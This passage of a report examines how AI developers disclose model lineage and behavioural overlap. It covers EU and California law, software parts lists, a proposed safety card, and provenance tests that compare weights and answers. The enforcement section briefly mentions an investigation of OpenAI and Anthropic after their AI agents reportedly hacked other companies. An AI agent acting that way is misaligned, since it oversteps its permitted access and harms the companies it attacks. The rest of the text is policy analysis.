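None of the index's 100 items covers how often a model makes the same mistakes as other models, so a company could earn a perfect score without disclosing anything about behavioral overlap. The form Anthropic filled in for Opus 5 has no field for it either, and the Anthropic and OpenAI system cards described earlier compare models mostly by total score.

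Developers could disclose more without running many new tests. IBM reported Granite's results on 12 benchmarks, including a score of 80.89 on GSM8K, a set of math problems. Calculating that score required grading Granite's answer to each problem, so IBM could also have published those answers.

Outsiders can already produce the answers for Granite themselves. Its weights are public, and IBM says anyone can repeat the tests with common open-source software.

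### How users learned what Composer 2 was built on

Sometimes the public learns which base model a developer used only because a user discovers it. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, released a coding model called Composer 2 without naming its base model in the announcement. A user soon found a model identifier in the product's network traffic that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

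Cursor then confirmed it. Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, said that about a quarter of the computing power used to train the finished model went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, acknowledged that the company should have mentioned Kimi from the start. Moonshot said that Cursor had used its model through an authorized commercial arrangement.

The share of computing power doesn't show how much of Kimi's behavior remained. Cursor's training could have changed how Composer 2 writes code without filling many of the base model's gaps in knowledge. A team that used Composer 2 to write code and Kimi K2.5 to review it would have had good reason to test how often the two models made the same errors, but the team couldn't have learned from the announcement that the models were related.

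The discovery also depended on luck, because the user wouldn't have found that clue if Cursor had given the model a neutral internal name. Hugging Face's base model field wouldn't have helped, because Cursor offered Composer 2 through its own product and didn't release the weights on Hugging Face.

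## Legal duties, parts lists and proposed card fields

EU law probably required Cursor to name Kimi K2.5 in a public document, though not necessarily in its announcement. Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. The official template has a line for the base model and another for models that generated training data. California's laws don't require developers to name either. None of these laws requires a developer to report how often its model makes the same mistakes as another.

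### What EU law says about other models

The main rule is Article 53 of the act. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, developers of general-purpose models must:

1. keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request
2. give information to companies that build the model into their own systems
3. have a policy for complying with copyright law
4. publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content

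The article itself does not mention base models or teachers. Neither does the European Commission's *Annex XII*, which lists the minimum information that system builders must receive. It requires the type and provenance of the training data, but not the names of any models.

Those names appear in two documents that put Article 53 into practice. The *Model Documentation Form*, part of a voluntary code of practice, covers the first two duties. Developers who don't follow the code must show that they comply in some other way. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers the fourth duty, and developers must use its template.

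| | Documentation form | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Base models the developer modified | Names, for system builders and regulators | Names, for everyone |
| Models that generated training data | Models and methods, for regulators who ask | Names if on the market, otherwise a description, for everyone |
| Models that scored answers during training | No specific question | Same as for models that generated data |
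| Models that cleaned or enriched data | No specific question | Left out |
| Free and open-source models | Exempt, unless they pose "systemic risk" | Included |

Both documents require a developer to name a base model only if it had already been placed on the market. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations.

The form discloses which models generated the synthetic data only to regulators, but the public summary names most of those models. Oddly, the insurance company would therefore learn more about Developer C's teacher models from the public summary than from the documentation meant for customers.

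The company could also ask C directly. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires developers who sign it to give system builders any further information they need to understand a model's capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days. The company could argue that it can't understand the fallback model's limitations without knowing whether that model learned from the company's drafting model. C could answer that the teacher's name is a trade secret, which the code allows it to protect.

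The Commission deliberately included distillation, and wrote in its notice that this information may help companies understand how others have used their models. A developer who distilled a model whose terms forbade it would therefore have to choose between admitting a breach of contract and breaking EU law.

### Parents the public summary can miss

A developer can fill in the template correctly and still leave out some of a model's parents. The largest gap concerns teacher models that the developer never released. The developer must provide information about such a teacher, including a general description of its training data if copyright owners or others need that description to exercise their rights. But the developer doesn't have to give the teacher a fixed label, so two models with the same unreleased teacher could look unrelated.

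Retired teacher models are a less obvious problem. The notice requires developers to name models that "have been placed on the market", which would include a model that its maker has since withdrawn, but the template's wording, "if available on the market", might not cover it. A developer that used a teacher in 2025 and published its summary after the teacher was retired could choose the reading it preferred.

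What C must disclose also depends on where it got the data. Suppose someone posts a million of A's answers online as a free dataset and C trains on it. C would report it under public datasets, not synthetic data. C would have to name the dataset if it made up more than 3% of the public data C used of that type, such as text, and otherwise could describe it in general terms. C would not have to name A's model in either case. If C bought the answers from a vendor that had generated them for its own purposes, a general description would again be enough unless the dataset was publicly known. C would have to name A's model only if C, or someone working for C, had generated the answers.

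The template also leaves out models that developers use "to clean or enrich data". Llama 3's ratings helped determine which web pages went into FineWeb-Edu, but a developer that used the same method on its own data probably wouldn't have to mention the rating model. The template does cover a model that scores answers during reinforcement learning, because it treats this scoring as training on the model's outputs.

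Data overlap is even harder to work out from a summary. Developers must list their large public datasets and the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Comparing two developers' lists can show which sites both used, but not whether they kept the same pages. Developers report the total amount of text only by choosing one of three ranges, which are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The top of the middle range is 10,000 times the bottom, and the template doesn't require developers to give the share of text from each source.

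### Most fine-tuned models fall outside the rule

A bigger limitation is that many developers who build on someone else's model don't have to publish a summary. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. Someone who modifies such a model takes on the duties only if the change is large enough. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model.

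Suppose C's fallback model started from a base model with 14 billion weights, which its developer had pretrained on 10 trillion tokens. C then fine-tuned it on a million answers from A's model, averaging 500 tokens each. A common estimate of training compute is:

- operations = 6 × (number of weights) × (number of training tokens)

That gives 8.4 × 10^23 operations for the base model and 4.2 × 10^19 for C's fine-tuning, or 0.005% as much. C would have to train on more than 3 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Developer B, which fine-tuned A's model into the checking model, would almost certainly be below it too. So the insurance company could read a summary for A's model but probably wouldn't find one for either model derived from it.

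Cursor exceeds the threshold. If a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the base model, Cursor's own training used about three times as much computing power as the base model's, or nine times the threshold. If Kimi K2.5 was already on the EU market, Cursor's summary would have to name it.

The threshold makes sense for a rule about training data, since a small fine-tune adds little data. It makes less sense for lineage, because as few as ten examples changed a model's behavior in the experiment with censored answers about Taiwan.

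Developers above the threshold need to describe only the data they added, as long as they name the original model and link to its summary if there is one. A reader could then trace a model's lineage back through the summaries until reaching a model whose developer didn't have to publish one. Developers who continue training a model already on the market must update its summary every six months, or sooner after a significant change.

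Developers of models placed on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. If they no longer have the information, or recovering it would be disproportionately difficult, they can say so and explain why. This allowance is reasonable, but some early parent models may never appear in any record as a result.

### Trade secrets and the start of enforcement

EU rules protect trade secrets mainly by giving different readers different amounts of detail. According to Margoni and King (2026), sensitive information goes to narrower audiences under confidentiality, while information needed for public accountability goes to everyone. In the public summary, developers don't have to name the data they licensed from copyright owners, because those owners already know about the deal. Developers can also keep their exact mix of data private.

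Regulators who receive the confidential documents must protect them. *Article 78* of the EU AI Act covers trade secrets and source code, with exceptions taken from the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, such as whistleblowing in the public interest. A developer therefore gets strong but not absolute protection for what it tells a regulator.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems, but left Article 53 unchanged. One change may still help some system builders. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires a company that supplies an AI model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's builder on the information the builder needs to comply with the act. The earlier wording covered suppliers of AI systems and components but didn't explicitly mention models. If the insurance company used its models to price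 life or health insurance, which the act treats as high-risk, it could try to write lineage into that agreement, but it would have to show that it needed the information to comply.

Enforcement of Article 53 began on August 2, 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the EU's AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases it can have a model withdrawn from the market. The office has said it prefers to begin with technical discussions.

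Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24. The office has also opened a reporting channel for system builders, which the insurance company could use to complain about a missing summary. At least one reported investigation concerns security rather than documentation. In *AI must remain under human direction*, Constantin (2026) cites a Euronews report that the office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies. Constantin adds that lawyers dispute how far the act reaches.

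The office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check individual works in the training data. It can check lineage more thoroughly by requesting the confidential record of the models that generated synthetic data and comparing it with the public summary. It could reasonably start with a vague public entry, such as Anthropic's list of model types for Opus 5.

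### California's two laws

California's AB 2013 covers more developers than the EU rule but requires less disclosure about other models. Since January 1, 2026, it has applied to generative AI systems released since 2022 and available to Californians, except those used only for security, operating aircraft, or national defense. Because it covers substantial fine-tuning, Developers B and C would probably have to publish summaries in California even if they didn't in the EU.

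The summary covers 12 topics, including the size and type of the data, copyright, licensing, personal information and collection dates. Only the twelfth concerns other models directly. The developer must say whether it used synthetic data generation and may add what the data was for, but C could comply by writing only "yes".

The first topic, the sources or owners of the datasets, might require more. If C trained on a million answers from A's model, A is arguably the source of that dataset. But the law requires only a high-level summary, and C could describe its source as "a commercial AI service". No topic requires developers to name a base model. AB 2013 covers the developers that the EU rules don't, but a system builder still couldn't tell from their summaries which models are related.

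The law remains in force while xAI's appeal is pending. Even if xAI loses, the insurance company won't learn the names of any teachers.

SB 53, California's other relevant law, is about catastrophic risk. As Chae and colleagues explain, it requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce such risks. The law defines a large developer as a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Most open-weight models took far fewer operations to train.

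Lineage can affect whether SB 53 applies, because a developer that modifies an earlier model has to count the computing power used in the original training run as well as its own. But the developer doesn't have to publish the earlier model's name, and it can remove trade secrets from the documents it publishes.

### Parts lists for software

Governments had already faced a similar problem with ordinary software. Most programs contain many components written by other people, and each component may contain others. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component that many Java programs used to record their activity. Many companies didn't know which of their products contained Log4j, so they had to search for it.

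A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a parts list that makes this search easier. In July 2021, a US agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, set out seven basic fields:

- the supplier of the component
- the component's name
- its version
- any other unique identifier
- how it depends on other components
- who wrote the parts list
- when they wrote it

A program can check every component on such a list against a database of known flaws. Someone who finds "Log4j 2.14" on the list knows which product to fix.

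The US government had started asking for these lists before the Log4j flaw came to light. In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds and used it to enter government networks. An executive order in May 2021 called for companies that sell software to federal agencies to provide parts lists. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of digital products to keep a parts list. The list must cover at least the components a product uses directly, and manufacturers don't have to publish it. A lineage rule with the same limits would require developers to list a model's parents but not its grandparents, and only regulators would be sure of seeing the list.

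Researchers have found that these lists can be missing or inaccurate. *An Empirical Study on Software Bill of Materials* (Xia, Bi and colleagues, 2023) interviewed 17 practitioners and surveyed 65, and reported that most outside components came without one. *On the Correctness of Metadata-based SBOM Generation* (2024) ran four popular list-making tools on the same open-source projects. The tools produced inconsistent lists, and all four left out components.

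Lineage records could easily be less complete than software parts lists. Programmers usually declare a program's components in files that a tool can read, and the tools still miss some. A finished model doesn't come with a file that names the model behind each training example, so a tool can only copy what the developer wrote down. Developers would need to record each parent model when they use it.

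### Parts lists for models

The two main formats for software parts lists now cover AI models. CycloneDX added machine learning models in version 1.5 (2023), and SPDX added sections for AI and datasets in version 3.0 (2024). Both let developers describe a model's training, limitations and test results in a form that programs can read.

SPDX 3.0 can represent much of the lineage graph described earlier, because it records named relationships between items. Developer C could enter three:

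1. The fallback model is a descendant of its base model.
2. A's model generated a dataset of answers.
3. C trained the fallback model on that dataset.

A program could follow the second and third entries to connect the fallback model to A's model, but the format has no separate label for distillation, and another developer might record the same facts differently. CycloneDX has a "pedigree" field that lists a component's ancestors. Its designers intended the field for software made by copying and changing other software, so it suits a base model better than a teacher. Developers would have to agree on how to enter teachers and rating models before system builders could compare lists automatically.

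Hugging Face's base model field is simpler, and the site infers how a model is related to its base model unless the developer specifies it. Converting these entries into either format would be easy, but it wouldn't add the missing teacher models.

Government guidance has moved more slowly than the formats. In August 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published a draft update of the basic fields for software parts lists. It added the component's license, a fingerprint of its contents, the tool that made the list, and the stage at which it did so. These would help identify a file of model weights, but the draft has no field for a teacher or a rating model. In a 2025 paper, the G7's cybersecurity working group argued for extending parts lists to AI, but guidance on these formats doesn't oblige a developer to name a teacher.

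### Why a model can't be patched like software

A software parts list is useful partly because the parts are separate. When Log4j's developers fixed its flaw, companies could replace the old version with the new one and leave the rest of their program mostly unchanged.

Fine-tuning produces a single set of weights, in which the parent model is not a separate part that can be replaced. If developer A corrects a false claim about insurance law in its own model, the model that developer B fine-tuned from it doesn't change. B could add its fine-tuning changes to A's corrected weights, but it worked out those changes for the old weights, so the result might not work well.

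How much work a correction takes depends on the link:

| Link to the parent | What the developer must do to use a corrected parent |
|---|---|
| Quantization | Compress the corrected weights |
| Merging | Repeat the merge |
| Adapter | Attach the adapter to the corrected model and test it, then retrain it if necessary |
| Fine-tuning | Repeat the fine-tuning |
| Distillation or synthetic data | Collect new outputs and train again |
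| Ratings | Score the answers or data again and train again |

Developer C has one of the hardest tasks on this list. It would have to buy a million new answers, even though most of the old ones may have been correct, or, more cheaply, fine-tune the existing model on corrected examples and test whether it still makes the false claim. A developer would face the same difficulty if a court ordered a parent model off the market. A company can remove a banned component from a program, but removing everything a model learned from a teacher usually means retraining it without that teacher.

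Hugging Face has a field that links an old model to its replacement, and the site follows a chain of these links to the latest version. This helps people who visit the old model's page, but it doesn't update models that other developers built from the old one. A lineage record for AI is therefore more useful for identifying people to warn than for replacing faulty components.

### The proposed safety card

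At ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Chae and colleagues proposed a "safety card" for open-weight models, designed to be compatible with the EU's documentation form. It contains the most detailed lineage questions of the documents considered here and includes separate parts on base models, upstream influence, synthetic data and AI feedback.

The table below fills in the main lineage fields for ClaimWriter 2, an invented version of the insurance company's fallback model. Developer C made it by fine-tuning Basalt-14B, an open model, on a million answers from Developer A's Quill 3 and 250,000 answers written by people. C then used a closed model, Gavel 1, to score 50,000 pairs of answers, and had people check 5,000 of the scores.

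| Field | Developer C's entry |
|---|---|
| **Base model** | |
| Name and version | Basalt-14B, version 1.1 |
| Further pretraining, merging or changes to the architecture | None |
| **Upstream influence** | |
| Models | Quill 3 and Gavel 1 |
| Access | Mixed (Quill 3 is open, Gavel 1 is closed) |
| Type of influence | Distillation; AI feedback |
| Scope of influence | Core capabilities; response style; refusal behavior |
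| Share of training data from upstream models | 80% of the fine-tuning examples |
| Share of alignment data from upstream models | 100% |
| **Synthetic data** | |
| Used | Yes |
| Type of source | Open-source model |
| Main source | Quill 3 |
| Duplicates removed | Yes |
| Content filtered | Partly |
| **AI feedback** | |
| Model | Gavel 1 |
| Checked by people | Partly, 10% |

The insurance company could see at once that its fallback model learned from its drafting model. If Developer B's card listed Quill 3 as a base model, the company could also see that all three of its models were related.

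The card also improves on a list of direct parents, because Chae and colleagues ask developers who build on a model to keep its lineage section and add their own changes to it. Anyone who fine-tuned ClaimWriter 2 would therefore still list Quill 3. Chae and colleagues also propose a new version of the Apache license, a common open-source license, that replaces the copyright notice with the model card. The existing license requires people to keep copyright notices when they pass on copies, so the change could make keeping the card a license condition.

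Filling in the card reveals two problems, though. C lists two upstream models in one field and two types of influence in another, so a reader can't be sure which model had which influence. The synthetic data and AI feedback entries make this clear for ClaimWriter 2, but they might not for a model with five teachers. Repeating the upstream section for each upstream model would fix this. The section also needs a version field for teachers, like the one for base models.

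"Share of training data" is ambiguous too. Quill 3 wrote 80% of the examples C used for fine-tuning. But if Basalt-14B's developer pretrained it on 10 trillion tokens and Quill's answers averaged 500 tokens each, those answers make up only 0.005% of all the text used to train ClaimWriter 2. A developer that wanted to play down the teacher model's role could truthfully report the second figure, so the card should give the share at each stage of training.

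The scope of influence is the least reliable entry. C knows what it hoped the fallback model would learn from Quill 3, but may not know what else the model learned. The researchers who trained an open-weight model on DeepSeek's financial answers had to test it to learn whether it had also become more censored. A ticked box should therefore count as C's expectation unless C also reports a test.

The card has a field for models used only to judge test results. Most definitions of lineage would exclude these models, but listing them helps readers interpret the scores. The card has no field for models that filter training data.

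Chae and colleagues didn't design the card for closed models that developers offer only as a service. A written record would be especially valuable for those models because outsiders can't examine their weights. Most of the lineage fields would work equally well for them, but their developers would have stronger reasons to refuse to fill them in.

The card has no field for behavioral overlap. The closest entry is a box that a developer ticks after comparing the new model's safety with that of its base model. The box doesn't record what the comparison found, and it doesn't cover teacher models or ordinary mistakes. ClaimWriter 2 could repeat three quarters of Quill 3's errors about insurance law, and C could complete every field without revealing this.

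## Checking a declared lineage, and who should measure overlap

Developers can leave a parent model off a card by mistake or on purpose. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* points out that model-sharing sites have no way to verify what developers enter. Outsiders can check some entries with a lineage test, which looks for traces of one model in another. These tests are much better at finding a base model than a teacher. If the insurance company doubted its model cards, it could probably confirm that its checking model descends from its drafting model, but it would have trouble confirming that its fallback model learned from the drafting model's answers.

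### Comparing weights

A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights and usually stays close to them, while separately trained models start from different random weights. Comparing two models' weights number by number can therefore help reveal whether one came from the other. But someone can easily defeat this test by shuffling a model's internal units, which changes the order of its weights without changing its answers.

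Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, get around this by comparing products of weights. A language model is a stack of blocks. In the simplest case, each block reads the model's current state through one weight matrix, *W*_in, and writes a correction through another, *W*_out. Their test has five steps:

1. Multiply the two matrices in each block to get *M* = *W*_out*W*_in. Shuffling the units between the matrices doesn't change this product.
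2. Subtract the part of *M* that independently trained models also have: *R* = *M* − (tr(*M*) ÷ *d*)*I*. Here *d* is the number of rows in *M*, tr(*M*) is the sum of its diagonal, and *I* is the identity matrix.
3. Compare *R* for every block of one model with *R* for every block of the other, using cosine similarity. A score of 1 means the same pattern and 0 means nothing in common.
4. Pair up the blocks to make the total similarity as high as possible, and take the average.
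5. Call the models related if the average is higher than any score the first model gets with independent models.

Among 45 pairs of small models built like GPT-2, every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair. The lowest-scoring descendant, a model that had lost 70% of its weights to compression, scored 0.855, while the highest-scoring unrelated model scored 0.004. Thakur and Khoury also tested Meta's Llama 2 7B. Its chat version and Vicuna, another fine-tune, both scored above 0.99. CodeLlama, which was trained much further, scored 0.336. Seven independently trained models with the same architecture all scored below 0.001.

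Seven models is a small sample to base an accusation on. If an eighth model is also independent, it has a one in eight chance of scoring highest, so the method guarantees only a false alarm rate of at most 12.5%. The wide gap between 0.336 and 0.001 suggests the true rate is much lower, but confirming that would take more independent models.

The test also requires the weights of both models, which must have the same depth and width. A determined developer could probably evade it by sacrificing some performance. In one attack on small networks, lowering the score to the threshold reduced the model's performance by 1.5%, and getting reliably below it reduced performance by 12%.

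Distilled students scored 0.002, no higher than unrelated models. A test of inherited weights should give this result, but it would therefore miss Developer C's use of A's answers.

In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) developed a test that works on models of different sizes. They reduce each weight matrix to one number, the square root of the sum of its squared weights, and list these numbers layer by layer. If one model has fewer layers, they stretch its list to match the other's. They then calculate the correlation between the lists for each of seven kinds of matrix and average the results.

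On more than 110 pairs, models with the same base scored close to 1. The test separated them perfectly from pairs in the same series but of different sizes, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, which still scored higher than unrelated models. A moderately high score, such as the 0.479 average for pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, can come from a shared design and training process, so it isn't evidence that one model inherited another's weights.

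Chen and colleagues' second score is lower the further fine-tuning has rotated the main directions in a model's weights. It was 0.976 for a Llama model fine-tuned on a tenth of a dataset, 0.889 for one fine-tuned on all of it, and 0.184 for the "thinking" version of Qwen3-4B. The insurance company could use this score to see how much Developer B changed A's model, but not whether B's version still makes the same mistakes.

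### Which model came first

Both tests give the same score whichever model is the parent, so neither can show who copied whom. Release dates often settle that, but not if a developer kept a model private for months.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, find the direction by adding a third relative. Suppose someone fine-tunes a parent into two children, and the two sets of changes are equally large and unrelated. From the parent, the children lie at right angles to each other, so the cosine between the two directions is 0. From either child, the parent and the other child are only 45 degrees apart, which is a cosine of 0.71. The model with the lower cosine is therefore probably the parent:

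- overlap at *A* = cosine of the angle between (*B* − *A*) and (*W* − *A*), where *A* and *B* are the weights of the two models in question and *W* is the weights of the third

This rule picked the right parent in 95.3% of decisions on 176 models from 16 families. It can fail when one child has changed much less than the other. If that child moved a tenth as far from the parent as the third model did, a cosine above 0.05 between their changes reverses the answer.

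Li and colleagues treated the parents named in developers' Hugging Face descriptions as the true parents. Errors in the model cards may therefore explain some of the test's apparent errors and some of its apparent successes.

### Comparing answers

Outsiders can't examine a closed model's weights, but they can compare its answers with those of a suspected parent. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, do this as follows:

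1. Write random short prompts whose next word is hard to predict.
2. Record the first token that each model produces for each prompt.
3. Calculate how often the suspected child and parent produce the same token.
4. Do the same for the suspected child and a set of unrelated control models.
5. Report a match only if the child agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with every control.

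Suppose Developer B's model agrees with Developer A's on 40% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 35%. The difference is four times its standard error, which is strong evidence that it isn't due to chance. With 300 prompts, the same difference would be only 1.3 times its standard error, which is too small to rule out chance.

Nikolić and colleagues tested 483 derived models from Hugging Face, each with at most 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the matches were correct, and the test found 80% to 90% of the real parent-child pairs. Adding prompts yielded more real pairs but also more false matches, because the test began to detect slight similarities between models that weren't parent and child. The choice of controls mattered even more. With four random controls, only 55% of matches were correct on one set of models and fewer than 10% on a more varied set.

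When Li and colleagues ran this test on their own models, it found 146 of 160 real pairs (91.25%) and raised one false alarm among 2,400 unrelated pairs, so 99.32% of its matches were correct. Even such a low false alarm rate could cause trouble in a large search, because checking a million unrelated pairs would produce about 400 false alarms.

False alarms are also more likely when two models learned from similar data. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with two Pythia models that EleutherAI trained separately, one on a public dataset and the other on the same dataset with duplicates removed. The two models agreed on 79.8% of tokens. One model fine-tuned from the first agreed with it on only 77.1%, and models from other developers agreed with it on 49% to 65%. Shared data made the two separately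 trained models so similar that the test would have declared them related, with a calculated probability of about one in 100,000 that the result was chance.

Comparing answers isn't a reliable way to find a model's teacher either. In Thakur and Khoury's experiment, distillation raised agreement between student and teacher by only 1.4 percentage points. An increase that small could easily come from shared data.

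Some interfaces also report the probability of each token, which can help show which model came first. Fine-tuning a model on a set of examples raises the probabilities it assigns to them, and models derived from it inherit the increase. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* uses these increases to build family trees. It found the right parent 74% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing in a tree of seven models. But the tester had to know the original model and every fine-tuning task, and have the training examples. A company that hired someone to fine-tune a model on its own data might have all that, but a typical buyer wouldn't.

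### Looking for the order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues' own test avoids the problem of shared data by checking for traces of the order in which a model processed its training text. Models memorize recent training text slightly better than earlier text. Developers usually shuffle their data, so two models trained separately on the same documents process them in different orders.

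The tester takes passages from the suspected parent's training data and measures the probability that the suspected child assigns to each one. The tester then subtracts an unrelated model's score, to correct for passages that any model would predict well. Finally, the tester checks whether passages from later in the parent's training tend to score higher. If the models are independent, there should be no such trend, however much data they share. The test also shows which model descends from which, because a model finished before the parent's training run can't contain a trace of the order of the data in that run.

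The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but they are detectable over enough passages. In tests of more than 40 fine-tuned models, all but six gave results that would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tries. In the three cases with the weakest evidence, fine-tuning had made the model much worse at predicting the original training text.

The test also revealed an apparent mistake in a published description. EleutherAI says it trained pythia-2.8b-deduped on the version of the data without duplicates, but Kuditipudi and colleagues found no trace of that version's order and a very strong trace of the full dataset's order.

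A test through a commercial interface would have cost about $180 at the May 2025 prices of GPT-4.1 mini. The bigger obstacle is access to the parent's training order, which most developers keep private, so Developer A could run the test on B's model but the insurance company couldn't. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of only part of its data, such as its Wikipedia articles, so that others could check the result. They tested models that had inherited weights, so it is unclear whether the method would work on a student like C's.

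| Test | What the tester needs | Reported result | Shows which came first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thakur and Khoury | Both models' weights, with the same depth and width | No errors on 97 pairs of small models | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Both models' weights | Perfect separation of models with the same base from others in the same series | No |
| Li and colleagues | The weights of three related models | Right parent in 95.3% of decisions | Yes |
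| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from both models and from good controls | 90–95% of matches correct; 80–90% of real pairs found | No |
| *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees* | Token probabilities and the fine-tuning examples | Right parent 74% of the time | Yes |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | The parent's training order and the other model's token probabilities, or estimates of them | Very strong evidence for all but six of more than 40 models | Yes |

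None of these tests can confirm that a developer trained its model without a teacher model. To check that entry, a regulator would have to ask for the developer's records, such as invoices for another model's answers or the code that collected them.

### The accusation against Solar Open

A dispute in South Korea shows how easily a weak test can lead to a public accusation. On January 1, 2026, Ko Seok-hyun, who runs an AI startup, claimed that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B model from GLM-4.5-Air, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage was competing in a government program that required each team to train its model from scratch. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko's evidence was that parts of the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the signals inside a model, were 96.8% similar.

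Upstage held a public session in Seoul the next day and disclosed the model's entire training record. Asia Business Daily reported that Upstage's chief executive, Kim Seonghoon, called the similarity a statistical illusion and said the company had trained the model from scratch on processors provided through the government program.

Upstage also faced an allegation about code. According to Digital Today, Kim said that Upstage had used parts of an open-source Hugging Face codebase in the software for running the model, which the license allowed, and had since corrected the attribution. Shared code of this kind isn't evidence of shared weights, because developers can run unrelated models with the same software.

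Two unrelated models could get such a high score because LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and stay positive. Suppose two models' weights both average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.18, and are otherwise unrelated. Their cosine similarity, a common measure in such comparisons, would be 1 ÷ (1 + 0.18²), or about 97%. Their correlation would be 0, because correlation subtracts the average first. Thakur and Khoury subtract the shared part of their matrices for much the same reason.

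The accuser's own repository, *solar vs glm*, now concludes that LayerNorm weights alone can't show whether one model derives from another. It reports a correlation of about 1.0 between GLM and INTELLECT, which was derived from it, compared with about 0.02 for Phi, an independent model. If Ko had published these two comparisons with the original claim, readers could have seen that a high raw similarity meant little.

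Upstage could answer within a day because it had kept its training records. Someone who fine-tunes models at home might not have such records, and a false accusation could do lasting damage. Before publishing a suspicious result, a tester should run the same test on a pair of models known to be related and on an unrelated pair trained on similar data, then ask the developer for an explanation. The nearly identical answers of text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, for example, justify asking Google and Writer about them, but not accusing either company of copying.

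### Should a card report overlap at all?

Outsiders need special access or luck to discover a model's lineage, but they can measure its behavioral overlap with another model by asking both the same questions. That weakens the case for making developers report the overlap.

The developer does have three advantages in measuring overlap. It has the model before release, so it could publish a figure on release day, when a system builder may already be deciding whether to use the model. It also knows exactly which version it tested. And if the figure turned out to be wrong, customers could hold the developer accountable, which they couldn't do with someone who posted a test anonymously online.

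But the developer also has an interest in the result and could choose a flattering comparison. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models shared far fewer errors with weaker open-weight models than with each other. The developer of a leading model could truthfully report only that model's overlap with weaker ones, even though customers are much more likely to pair it with another leading model. The figure would also omit every model released afterward.

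A rule could prevent much of this by specifying the comparison or by having someone other than the developer do the calculation. There are three main ways to do that.

An independent body could choose a panel of five well-known models, and every developer would report its model's overlap with each. The figures would be comparable and short enough for a card, and developers couldn't choose easy comparisons. But a system builder usually wants to know how much two models outside the panel overlap, and the panel figures are little help with that. Suppose two models and a panel model each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and each of the two shares 60 errors with the panel model. The two could share anywhere from 20 to 100 errors with each other. The panel would also need new members every year or so, and figures from different panels wouldn't be comparable.

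Each developer could run its model once on a common test and publish its answer to every question. Anyone could then calculate the overlap between any two models, using whichever formula suited their purpose. For 50 models, 50 sets of answers would be enough to compare all 1,225 pairs. The same answers would also show how often the models in each of the 19,600 possible groups of three fail together, which can't be calculated from pairwise figures.

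The files would be small. The Hugging Face leaderboard discussed earlier had 12,032 questions, so 50 models would produce about 600,000 answers, most of them a single letter. Developers would also need to publish the model version, prompts and settings. They wouldn't need to publish the model's reasoning, so rivals would get little they could use for distillation.

A third party could keep a public register by running the tests, storing the answers and publishing the overlaps. This would spare small developers the work and stop large ones from choosing their own tests, and the register could add new models as they came out. Running the models might be cheap. At the cost per model of Chen's core experiments, 50 models would cost about $160. Writing good questions, replacing them and checking the answers would cost far more. The register would also need steady funding from someone other than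 the developers whose models it tests.

| | Fixed panel of five | Item-level answers | Public register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | Each developer | Each developer | The third party |
| Results needed for 50 models | 250 overlap figures | 50 sets of answers | 50 sets of answers |
| Added by a 51st model | 5 figures | 1 set | 1 set |
| Pairs covered | Only those with a panel model | All 1,225 | All 1,225 |
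| Main weakness | Says little about other pairs | Developers could report false answers | Depends on funding and access |

If developers instead listed every overlap on their cards, each of the 50 cards would need 49 figures, and a 51st model would make all 50 cards out of date. Publishing item-level answers avoids this, because a model's answers stay valid when a new model appears.

Combining the last two designs would probably work best. The card would link to the model's item-level answers, and a register would calculate the overlaps and repeat some of the tests to catch falsely reported answers. Repeating tests is easy with open-weight models. With closed models, the register would have to trust that the developer's interface provides the same version that customers use.

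### Leaked questions and models tuned to look different

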